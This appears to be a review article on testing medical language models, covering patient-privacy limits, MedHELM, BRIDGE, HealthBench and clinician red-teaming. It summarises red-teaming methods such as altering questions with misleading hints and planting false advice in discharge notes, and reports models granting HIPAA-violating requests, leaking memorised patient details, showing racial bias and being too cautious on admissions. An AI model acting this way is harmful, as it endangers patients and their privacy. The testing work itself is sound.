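The researcher can still tell the provider that the model omitted blood thinners in 1.5% of cases, mostly when the restart date appeared only in a typed note. The provider's engineers can then invent notes with that feature and see whether the model makes the same mistake. This works if the researcher has identified the cause correctly. If the omissions came from an unusual abbreviation or the length of the record, the model may make no mistakes on the invented notes, leaving the engineers without an error to fix.

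Under the agreement, an engineer at the provider could instead apply for access to MIMIC, run the researcher's published code and find the same 30 notes. Studying why the model failed could well count as scientific research, but adding the notes to a commercial model's training data would be much harder to justify.

These terms also help researchers keep the test valid. A model trained on a test's records and answers can score well by memorizing them, and a provider that stores nothing cannot train later models on them.

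### MedHELM

Stanford's MedHELM combines public datasets, restricted ones like MIMIC, and records that never leave the institution. The question about the 70-year-old man's bleeding risk comes from MedHELM. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in January, lists 121 tasks that people in health care perform, from suggesting diagnoses to scheduling staff. The researchers asked 29 clinicians to check the list and then assembled 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, to cover its 22 subcategories.

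Of the 37 datasets, 16 are public, seven are gated (users need approval) and 14 are private. The researchers withheld the private ones to protect patients, comply with regulations and keep the material out of models' training data. Many of these came from Stanford's own hospital system and cover routine work for which no public test existed, such as deciding which referrals to accept. Others contain mental health counselling from India and care plans from Nigeria.

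To get a score on the private tests, a developer submits a model through MedHELM's public code repository. The Stanford team runs it in a secure environment and posts the result on a public leaderboard. As in federated evaluation, the model goes to the data, but a single institution does the testing. The developer learns the model's score but does not receive the patient records behind its wrong answers.

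Bedi and colleagues tested nine models and calculated how often each one beat another on the same benchmark. DeepSeek R1 and the January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini each won 66% of these comparisons. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) each won 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) won 58%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 23%. The newest version with a stated date was 11 months old when the article appeared, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

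The differences between kinds of work may last longer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the nine models averaged between 0.76 and 0.89 on communicating with patients but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. The researchers suggest that models may have seen little administrative data in training. The scoring could also explain part of the gap, since administrative tests often have one correct answer, while other language models grade the free-text replies to patients. Either way, developers would benefit from reading the failures in the weakest category, but Stanford built tests for that category from records it cannot release.

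Grading also creates a privacy problem. A panel of three language models scores each free-text answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity, so any patient information in the answer reaches three more models, which must also run under the hospital's protections. To check the panel's scores, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers from two of the benchmarks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the panel's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. The panel therefore did about as well as a clinician on those two benchmarks, but nobody has shown that it does equally well on the private ones.

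### How many published tests use real records

The 5% figure comes from *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a 2025 JAMA review of 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Five percent is about 26 studies. The others relied on material such as exam questions and invented cases.

Newer counts are higher. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 studies published up to September 2025, of which 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, close to the 24% in the ophthalmology review. Part of the increase is probably real, because hospitals have since gained ways to run language models securely. But the reviewers searched and classified studies differently, so the difference between the older and newer percentages does not measure a trend. At least a quarter of the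 4,609 studies had a sample size below 30. By the rule of three, a study that finds no dangerous errors in 30 cases cannot rule out a rate of one in ten.

Researchers have also built new tests from existing records. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 87 tasks in nine languages, drawn from 59 datasets. Hospital notes and clinical case reports supplied 68 of the tasks, and online consultations between patients and doctors supplied the other 19. Bedi and colleagues wrongly say that BRIDGE does not use real patient records. BRIDGE adds no new records, though, because Wu and colleagues accepted only datasets that others could already download or request. They note that privacy concerns left so few of these that some tasks share sources.

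The team needed the combined facilities of three institutions to test 95 models. Most of the open models, whose files anyone can download, ran on a server at Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group that led the project. OpenAI's models ran in that group's protected part of Microsoft's cloud, Gemini in the Mayo Clinic's part of Google's cloud, and DeepSeek R1 in a Microsoft system managed by Stanford. The team could not test some newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because of limits on access and resources within HIPAA-compliant systems. Developers can now submit models for testing without seeing the data, and the leaderboard lists 107 models.

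To show how far exams mislead, Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* reports that one model scored 92 on medical licensing exams and 44.8% on BRIDGE. In the study, DeepSeek R1 scored 92 on the exam and 44.2 on BRIDGE, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE. The comparison also exaggerates the gap. BRIDGE's overall score averages several measures, and the measure for summaries counts how many words the model shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score far below 100.

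MIMIC also lacks long-term patient records, which testers need to judge advice about chronic disease. Stanford HAI has released three de-identified datasets to fill this gap. Together they cover 25,991 patients and 441,680 visits, or about 17 visits per patient. The access procedure is modelled on PhysioNet's, and the licence allows only non-commercial use, so a company improving a product faces much the same contractual obstacle as with MIMIC.

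### Testing only on a hospital's own computers

*"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) describes tests at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland under the conditions that PhysioNet recommends. The researchers could not send patient data to outside services, so they ran six open models on a hospital server. The models had 8 to 24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. All the patients had consented to research use of their data.

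The server limited the choice of models. Its three graphics cards had 72 gigabytes of memory between them and could not handle the compact number format in which companies distribute many models. The team had to store each parameter in four bytes instead of two, so the largest model needed about

24 billion × 4 bytes = 96 gigabytes

and part of it had to run from the server's slower main memory. A model with 70 billion parameters would have needed 280 gigabytes.

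The models worked in French, except when translating into English, and received instructions but no worked examples. Several tasks used the F1 score, which combines recall *R* (the share of the true items that the model finds) with precision *P* (the share of its reported items that are true):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that finds 87% of the items and reports no false ones scores 0.93.

| Task | Test material | Best result |
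| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a planted fact about a purple dinosaur | 500 discharge letters, half with the fact | F1 of 0.998 |
| Find names, dates and other identifying details | 3,687 documents | F1 of 0.34 |
| Find side effects of immune therapy | 400 discharge letters | F1 of 0.35 |
| Translate from French to English | 20 discharge letters | Clinicians satisfied with three models |
| Summarise for clinicians | 40 discharge letters | 0.169 out of 1 for word overlap, adjusted for length |
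| Rewrite for patients | 14 discharge letters | Clinicians dissatisfied with readability |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatment | 10 neurology cases | No model rated satisfactory on any criterion |

The second task matters most for privacy because a hospital might hope to have a small local model remove identifying details from its records before sending the text to a stronger model elsewhere. Five of the six models scored zero at finding names, and one of them answered "John Doe" for every document. An older and much smaller kind of language model scored 0.94, but the hospital had trained it on 3,010 documents in which people had marked the identifying details. A hospital can therefore de-identify records on site, but it may first need staff to label thousands of real ones.

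The Lausanne team ran no large commercial model on the same letters, so its scores do not show exactly how much accuracy a hospital loses by running models locally. The samples for the hardest tasks were also very small. BRIDGE allows a better comparison because all its models answered the same questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, which the Lausanne team also tested, scored 29.0, about two-thirds of the top score of 44.8. Qwen3-30B, an open model only slightly larger than the biggest in Lausanne, scored 41.8. With five worked examples in each prompt, the open MedGemma-27B scored 52.0 and the best commercial model scored 55.5.

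On that evidence, a hospital with a modern server loses little by testing locally, while one with old graphics cards may lose a lot. Wu and colleagues ran most of their open models on eight Nvidia H100 processors. When Bedi and colleagues tried small models on hardware outside the cloud, the long patient histories in some tests did not fit in its memory. Running the full set of tests in a private cloud cost them $805 to $1,850 per model, which is cheap for a large hospital but may be too much for a small clinic that wants to retest every new version.

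Better hardware does not help a hospital whose doctors use a commercial model that runs only on the provider's servers. The commercial model may make errors that tests of a local model would not reveal. To find them, the hospital has to send the commercial model either real records, under a contract that protects them, or invented ones.

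## Clinicians red-teaming with invented cases

A tester who invents the patient can type the case into any commercial model without a hospital contract, an ethics waiver or a secure server. HIPAA protects only information about real people, so the tester can also publish the case with the model's wrong answer, and other teams can rerun it on newer models.

### The Stanford exercise

The 80 participants in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* worked in teams that each had at least one doctor and one computer scientist. They wrote hard but realistic prompts, such as requests for a treatment plan or a summary of a note, and the organisers told them to leave out commands that nobody would type in real care.

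The clinicians based their prompts on patients they had treated and on hypothetical cases. The organisers also handed out newly written notes about fictitious patients, so teams could test how ChatGPT handled identifiers without exposing real patients. This was a sensible precaution, because the prompts went to OpenAI's ordinary services. Cases recalled from practice carry more risk, because an unusual combination of details might identify the patient. The paper describes no check for this, although the prompts it prints mostly give little beyond age, sex, ethnicity and condition.

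Six medical students graded 1,504 responses, four to each of 376 prompts. Two students judged each response and a third settled disagreements. They looked for advice that could harm a patient (safety), unwarranted disclosure of identifying information (privacy), factual errors (accuracy), and discrimination or stereotypes (bias).

| Model | Version tested | Inappropriate responses to 376 prompts |
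| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | November–December 2023 | 97 (25.8%) |
| GPT-4 | November–December 2023 | 62 (16.5%) |
| GPT-4 with internet access | November–December 2023 | 67 (17.8%) |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 77 (20.5%) |

Of the 303 inappropriate responses, 156 contained factual errors, 101 showed bias, 71 were unsafe and 31 breached privacy. Some had more than one fault.

People wrote these prompts to make ChatGPT fail, so the percentages do not estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. The comparison between versions is more useful because every version answered the same prompts. Later versions gave inappropriate answers to 81 of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, or 29%. The paper's abstract gives this share as 21.5%, but 81 is 21.5% of all 376 prompts.

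Invented cases are especially good for finding bias because a tester can change the patient's race and nothing else, while two real patients almost never differ in only one respect. When teams varied only the race of a patient who had fallen, the models included pain treatment in the plan for White patients and left it out for Black patients.

### The Toronto workshop

On August 15, 2024, 46 people at the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference in Toronto spent about two hours on a similar exercise. The organisers assumed that clinicians want to do right by their patients, so participants looked for harmful answers to well-meant questions (Machine Learning for Healthcare, *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, 2024). They found 32 prompts that produced such answers (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, 2025). In response to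 one, GPT-4o suggested a knee replacement for a woman whose symptoms pointed to sciatica or an inflamed bursa.

Participants recorded only the bad answers, so the workshop produced no failure rate. The organisers repeated the prompts two to four months later. Faults recurred in 27 of 37 attempts (73%) on the models where participants had first reported them, and appeared in 62 of 103 attempts (60%) on other models.

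Companies may have updated GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the meantime. But the workshop also used Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, open models whose files don't change once downloaded. Four of their 11 faults did not recur either, probably because of chance or a difference in settings. A developer who reruns a failed prompt once and gets a good answer therefore cannot conclude that the fault is fixed. A fault that appears in 73% of runs will be absent from a single rerun 27% of the time, and from three in a row about 2% of the time.

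### Letting software do the attacking

Both exercises depended on a few hours of clinicians' time. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, first released in August 2025, that automates the work. Its attacking program takes an exam question that a model has answered correctly, alters it and checks the model's new answer. If the model is still right, the program tries another alteration, for up to five rounds. The alterations include irrelevant stories, misleading hints and physiologically impossible measurements.

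The researchers tested 15 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the program turned 94% of correct answers into wrong ones. That number depends heavily on how many tries the program gets. If each alteration works with probability *q*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is

1 − (1 − q)^5

which reaches 94% when *q* is only 43%.

In a separate test of bias, Pan and colleagues used 415 cases. A sentence that invited a common reasoning error, such as deferring to an authority, changed the models' recommendations in 81% of them. Changing the patient's identity, language or emotional tone changed about 24% each. For factual errors they reused 131 prompts from the Stanford exercise that had reliably defeated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they could do because Stanford had published its prompts. The nine commercial models gave false information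 on 63% of these and the six open ones on 73%. (The paper also gives an overall average of 74%, but these two figures imply about 67%.)

*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) reports much more favourable results for models from the same period. Three clinicians wrote 1,500 scenarios, and the team, from the software company John Snow Labs, tested eleven models on a random 690 of them. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.79 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.98 for GPT-5 and a model called X-BAI. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.97 but scored zero on at least one scenario.

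GPT-5 scored the responses first, including its own, and people checked 10% of them. Most of their corrections were in dangerous situations such as chest pain or suicidal thoughts, where GPT-5 had overrated sympathetic answers that left out an urgent step.

The two studies' results differ so much largely because Pan and colleagues kept altering a question until the model failed, while Feier and colleagues scored a single response and gave partial credit. Neither result estimates the share of a hospital's patients who would get bad advice. The newest models in the two studies came out in August 2025. In the later study, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.89 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for GPT-5, so current models probably do better still on the same scenarios.

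Developers also use such questions for training. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) constructed about 10,000 adversarial questions in Chinese for its medical model. Over two months, 160 physicians, 90% of them residents, reviewed tasks for the project, and the developers can use their scores and edits as human feedback to train the model. The model failed 6.4% of the items five times. At least two licensed clinicians examined each of these items, and the developers rewrote or removed any on which they disagreed.

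### What invented cases leave out

Clinicians can only write cases about hazards they think of. They readily think of wrong doses, dangerous drug combinations and racial bias, but are less likely to think of a drug that has been temporarily stopped, like the ferry passenger's warfarin.

Real records also contain unplanned mistakes. One note may list a penicillin allergy and another say the patient has none. Doctors often copy yesterday's note into today's, so a problem that has cleared up can stay in the record for days. The Stanford paper cites a study that traced 2.6% of diagnostic errors at two large medical centres to copying and pasting. A person inventing a case usually starts from the right answer and writes a record that agrees with it.

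Invented cases can only partly test how a model handles abbreviations. One of Stanford's invented notes used "SCDs" for the compression devices that help prevent blood clots, and the model stated that the patient was receiving nothing to prevent clots. In other notes, SCD means sickle cell disease. Writers can include the abbreviations they know, but they are less likely to know those used by staff at other hospitals.

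Long patient histories are even harder to invent. Patients in Stanford HAI's datasets average 17 visits, more than anyone can write in a two-hour workshop. In *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security*, Wang, Zhang and Yagemann (2025) propose testing with artificial records because these need no ethics approval, but they concede that such records lack the complexity of real ones.

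Testers who concentrate on the worst case can also miss the effects of ordinary differences in wording. *Green Shielding* (2026) argues that red-teaming does not show how harmless variation in users' questions affects the answers they get.

The rule of three does not apply to invented cases, because they are not a random sample of a hospital's patients. A model that passes 6,000 of them could still often make dangerous errors in real care.

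### Do the results carry over to real records?

A study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 comes closest to directly comparing invented cases with real records. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues gave 20 models false medical claims in social media discussions, 300 invented vignettes that physicians had checked, and real discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted in each. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' institution, reports only nine models.) The discharge notes came from MIMIC, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). In one, the researchers inserted advice that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk.

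Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models accepted false claims more often in discharge notes than in social media. A team that tested only casual questions would therefore probably have underestimated the risk in hospital notes. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that an appeal to authority made models more likely to accept a claim. This weakness appeared in the invented vignettes as well as in the combined results.

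The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the study does not show how models handle doctors' real mistakes. The method is still useful because a hospital could plant a known error in its own notes, which would give it realistic text and a definite answer to mark against. HIPAA allows this as part of health care operations.

Balazadeh and colleagues summarise two studies from 2024 that used only real records. Hager and colleagues tested open models on 2,400 cases from MIMIC and found them poor at diagnosis and at planning tests and treatment. Williams and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 10,000 emergency visits in San Francisco, including whether to admit the patient, and found the models worse than physicians and too cautious. Neither study is described as including invented patients matched to the real ones, so it is unclear how much of the models' difficulty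 came from the records themselves.

Results do not carry over reliably from one set of invented cases to another. When Pan and colleagues switched from exam questions to health conversations written by physicians, GPT-4o fell in the ranking and Google's MedGemma rose. A model's rank on invented cases is therefore a poor guide to its rank on a hospital's own records. A failure on a realistic invented case is still good evidence of a weakness, since a real patient could present in the same way. A pass is much weaker evidence of competence, because most failures in the NHS medication study came from misjudging the patient's situation or how care works, and a short vignette leaves out most of that context.

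### Testing whether a model leaks patient data

A fictitious patient is enough to test whether a model will help someone break privacy rules. Pan and colleagues wrote 81 scenarios in which granting the user's request would violate HIPAA or the GDPR. On average, the 15 models granted the request 86% of the time, and 67% of the time when instructed to follow privacy law. In the Stanford exercise, none of the responses to the notes with fictitious identifiers warned the user against giving such information to a public chatbot.

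Testers can also check whether a model unnecessarily repeats sensitive details. In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) avoided hospital records by planting invented facts, such as homelessness or suicidal thoughts, in published case reports, which they admit lack the abbreviations and disorder of real notes. Med42-v2-8B, a small medical model, revealed at least one planted fact in 72.8% of its answers. Further training cut this to 38.9% and made the answers more useful. Adding random noise to the model's choice of words cut it to 20.5%, but usefulness fell from 3.87 to 3.03 out of 5.

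An automated judge decided what counted as a leak. It caught 90.7% of the leaks that people had marked (*R*) and had an F1 score of 75.3%. Rearranging the F1 formula gives its precision:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.753 × 0.907 / (1.814 − 0.753) ≈ 0.64

About a third of the flagged answers were not leaks in the annotators' view. The definition of a leak is also debatable. In the paper's example, a patient lives in a car and cannot refrigerate injections. The answer that counts as private recommends "proper medication storage" without giving the reason, which a clinician planning the discharge needs to know.

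Clinicians cannot use invented cases to find out whether a model has memorised real patients' records. That test requires a model trained on real records and a tester who has access to them. The tester usually gives the model the opening of a training record and checks whether it continues with the text that follows in the original. Without the original, a tester who sees a name and a date in the output cannot tell whether the model memorised them or made them up.

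Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, ran such a test at Yale. They trained Llama 3 8B further on 10,000 inpatient records, deliberately leaving the identifiers in. After training, the model's first diagnosis was correct for 54.8% of patients, up from 48.6%. They then tested whether the model would reproduce at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from a record. Given the record's first 50 tokens, it did so in 2.3% of tests, compared with none before training. Given 500 tokens, it did so in 28.2%, compared with 7.2% before training. The 7.2% presumably reflects stock phrases and repetition, since the model had not yet trained on the records.

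Across 10,000 outputs, the researchers confirmed 3,192 identifiers against the patients' notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. These figures overstate how many patients someone could identify. Safe Harbor permits ages under 90, and the name in the paper's example belongs to a doctor. The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the notes and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, but 23 of these gave only the patient's gender. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including histories of substance use, which are more worrying because software that removes names and dates would leave them in.

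Stopping training earlier would not have solved the problem. The team trained a second model on the same records, and its memorisation rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while its diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

Researchers without access to a hospital's records can test models trained on MIMIC, because PhysioNet can give them the same data. This is partly why Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues chose EHRMamba2 for *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025). The model predicts the medical codes for a patient's future diagnoses, drugs and tests. The researchers gave it varying amounts of a patient's record, removed codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and had it predict the rest many times. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the predictions.

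| Information given to the model | Flagged for infectious disease | Flagged for substance abuse | Flagged for mental illness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic facts such as age and sex | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 | 49 | 8 |
| First 20 codes | 8 | 41 | 11 |
| First 50 codes | 23 | 162 | 202 |

With 50 codes, between 41% and 72% of the flagged patients had the diagnosis, depending on the category. But the model may have inferred a correct diagnosis rather than memorized it. One patient had a very low count of a type of immune cell, and predicting HIV from that is medically reasonable. Another record showed little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. The researchers treated this case as suspicious, though a doctor might also wonder about alcohol. They run further tests on such cases, meant to distinguish memorization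 from inference.

A vendor needs a hospital's original records to test whether a model trained on them still reproduces them, so it can't run this memorisation test after returning or destroying the hospital's PHI at the end of their contract. The hospital and vendor would have to run the test before then, or the hospital would have to run it later on its own copy.

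## Doctors' feedback without patient records: HealthBench

In a red-team exercise, clinicians grade the answers of particular models, and someone has to grade again for each new version. For HealthBench, released in May 2025, OpenAI had physicians write down in advance what a good answer to each question should contain, and anyone can score a new model against those criteria. The test uses no hospital records, so OpenAI could publish it.

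OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The test has 5,000 conversations in which a member of the public or a clinician consults an AI model. Software generated some of them, and people trying to expose models' weaknesses produced others. The scoring rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

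### How a rubric becomes a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. The model under test reads the whole conversation and answers the last message. A second language model, the grader, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for one conversation is

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total positive points available)

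Suppose a woman writes that her father came home yesterday after a bleed and she doesn't know whether to give him his warfarin. An invented rubric might have three criteria:

- +10: tells her to phone the hospital today to confirm the restart date
- +5: asks why her father takes warfarin
- −8: tells her to give him a dose before she has checked

A model tells her to phone the ward today and to give him the usual dose in the meantime. This response meets the first and third criteria, so it scores (10 − 8) / (10 + 5) = 2/15, or 0.13. The score is above zero even though the advice could cause another bleed. Anyone who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice has to count the negative criteria separately.

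An answer that met only the third criterion would score −8/15, or −0.53. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench weights every conversation equally and clips only the final average to between 0 and 1. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o scores 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Its average before clipping may have been negative.

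On the full test, GPT-4o scored 32.0 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2. These averages can hide unreliable answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the worst-case performance of models at the time was a third lower. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent collection of medical tests, reran HealthBench on eight models and left it out because it no longer separated them well.

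### Training on rubrics

A rubric can also replace the reward model that developers usually train on people's preferences. The developer has the model write several answers to one question, scores each against the rubric, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In one common method, the developer subtracts the average score from each score before adjusting the model. If three answers to the woman's question score 1, 0.13 and −0.53, the average is 0.2 and the training signals are +0.8, −0.07 and −0.73. Training strongly discourages the third answer but barely discourages the second, although both tell her to give the dose.

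Physicians' rubrics for invented cases let a developer with no access to patient records use expert judgement efficiently. The developer can keep a rubric indefinitely and use it to score any number of answers, whereas a doctor's correction of a discharge summary applies to a single draft and is hard to make sense of without the patient's record.

*Health-SCORE* (2026) trained health models on a separate set of rubrics that was easier to scale and kept the physicians' rubrics for testing, so that models would not be tested on the criteria they had learned from.

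Training also passes a rubric's mistakes on to the model. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) describes how clinicians adapting HealthBench for Japan found a rubric that contradicted itself. For a 50-year-old's question about screening, one criterion gave seven points for listing tests for other conditions and another gave seven for general lifestyle advice, while others took points away for straying from the question. The clinicians also doubted the evidence for a seven-point penalty for suggesting cold to treat leg cramps.

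### The MedHELM critique and HealthBench Professional

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) criticised HealthBench's design in the preprint of their MedHELM paper. They wrote that it treats the model like a patient advice line, working alone and asking no follow-up questions. They also thought its rubrics favoured exhaustive, cautious answers and that it omitted routine clinical work such as reviewing orders and writing notes. They described the dialogues as "single-turn", which is right in that the model writes only one reply, though many of the conversations contain several messages. Nigam Shah, one of the team, had been more positive when HealthBench came out, telling Fierce Healthcare that it was "highly complementary" to MedHELM because it covered situations outside health systems.

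In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that tests models on clinicians' questions. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides about OpenAI's paper, explains how 190 physicians in 50 countries produced the benchmark. A physician talked with the AI, wrote a rubric for the conversation and rated the response from 1 to 7. A second physician reviewed the conversation for realism and difficulty and checked the rubric. In a third phase, physicians resolved anything still ambiguous.

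OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations, keeping 525 of 15,079 candidates. The hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. About a third of the final examples came from red-teaming, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. A score of 60 therefore does not mean that a model fails 40% of the time in ordinary use.

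OpenAI calls this material "real clinician chats" in its paper's title. In the good-faith conversations, according to OpenMFM, physicians used ChatGPT for Clinicians for routine clinical, academic and research work. In the rest, they tried to make it fail. The physician and the chat are real in both, but the patient could be real, disguised or invented. The slides do not mention how OpenAI kept patients' details out of the published conversations. A US doctor bound by HIPAA would need a patient's authorization to publish a conversation in which that patient was recognisable.

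The new benchmark answers some of the MedHELM team's objections. About half of the tasks ask for advice on diagnosis or treatment, and 27% involve writing and documentation. Long answers now lose points. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula, in which *s* is the original score and *ℓ* is the answer's length in characters:

adjusted score = s − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2,000)

A 4,400-character answer loses 0.07, or seven points on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

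Follow-up questions are still a weak point. Of the 525 tasks, 115 include a follow-up message from the user, but the model writes only the final reply. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, found that a standard testing program passed on only the user's last message, which might be just a request to put the previous answer in a table. When they supplied the full conversation, their own company's system gained five or six points, depending on the grader, which is more than many of the gaps between competing models.

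### Scores on HealthBench Professional

| System | Tester and date | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (GPT-5.4) | OpenAI, April 2026 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI, April 2026 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, April 2026 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenAI, April 2026 | 43.8 |
| Physicians | OpenAI, April 2026 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | KMed team, November 2026 | 59.1 |
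| Claude Opus 5 | KMed team, November 2026 | 57.8 |

The KMed team ran the models without extended reasoning, so the November figures probably understate what the models can do. In OpenAI's tests, more reasoning added 5.6 to 7.3 points to GPT-5.4's score. Newer models do better still. In InclusionMed's runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored above 61 in all five kinds of clinical work the team distinguished.

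The physicians had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. ChatGPT for Clinicians beat them most clearly on writing and documentation, by 64.1 to 32.1. On the difficult good-faith conversations, the two were statistically tied. A physician's low score means that the answer missed many of the points another physician had listed. It does not show that the answer would have harmed anyone. In a comparison without rubrics, described in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians also rated answers from the newer GPT-5.5 Instant above those of other physicians.

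OpenAI built the benchmark, and its GPT-5.4 grades the answers, including those of OpenAI's own models. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that their system scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of cases may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, since the physicians judged difficulty by how those models performed, and a case that is hard for one company's model may be easy for another's. Nobody has shown whether this outweighs any advantage OpenAI's models get from being graded by GPT-5.4.

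### How far physicians agree

For the original HealthBench, OpenAI also asked physicians to judge whether answers met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. In nearly every case, two physicians had judged the same answer on the same criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The remaining 77.5% sounds like good agreement, but physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians reach roughly

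(0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.36

Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of the variation in their judgements. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it, the criterion for 15.8%, and the particular case or chance for the other 81.8%, so replacing the harshest graders would hardly reduce the variation.

*Health-SCORE* reports that HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the seven themes. The grader can therefore stand in for one physician, but a second physician might disagree with it, just as they might with a colleague. Clearer criteria may not reduce that disagreement much. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when researchers clarified rubrics without using human labels, AI graders agreed more with one another but no more with people.

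Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that a test's designers could address, which is ambiguous or missing information in the conversation. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases with this problem, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medicine itself has no settled answer. HealthBench omits some information on purpose, to see whether the model asks for it, and these gaps explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, a designer who removes a patient's details to protect privacy may also make it harder for physicians to agree on what a good answer is.

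### What a typed question leaves out

A doctor who types a question has already decided which facts matter. The ferry passenger's doctor might ask when a 91-year-old with a mechanical valve should restart warfarin after a thigh bleed. A model could answer this perfectly and still omit warfarin from his discharge summary, because the question already includes the fact that he takes warfarin, which the hospital's AI failed to find in the notes. HealthBench Professional includes summarising and note-writing, but the model works from what the physician has put into the chat, so the benchmark does not test work inside a hospital's record system.

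InclusionMed also ran PhysicianBench, in which a model must find information in a simulated health record system, carry out the doctor's instructions and document what it did. The ranking changed considerably.

| Model | HealthBench Professional: clinical decisions | HealthBench Professional: safety and ethics | PhysicianBench: cases passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 62.5 | 46% |
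| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.9 | 59.9 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 51.0 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 21.0 | 55% |

The records explain only part of the change. PhysicianBench also requires the model to use software, and a case counts as passed only if every step is right. The ten best models failed least often at retrieving data, with a median failure rate of 4.9%, compared with 12.8% for clinical reasoning and 17.4% for carrying out actions. Still, a hospital that chose a model for record-keeping by its HealthBench Professional score could easily choose the wrong one.

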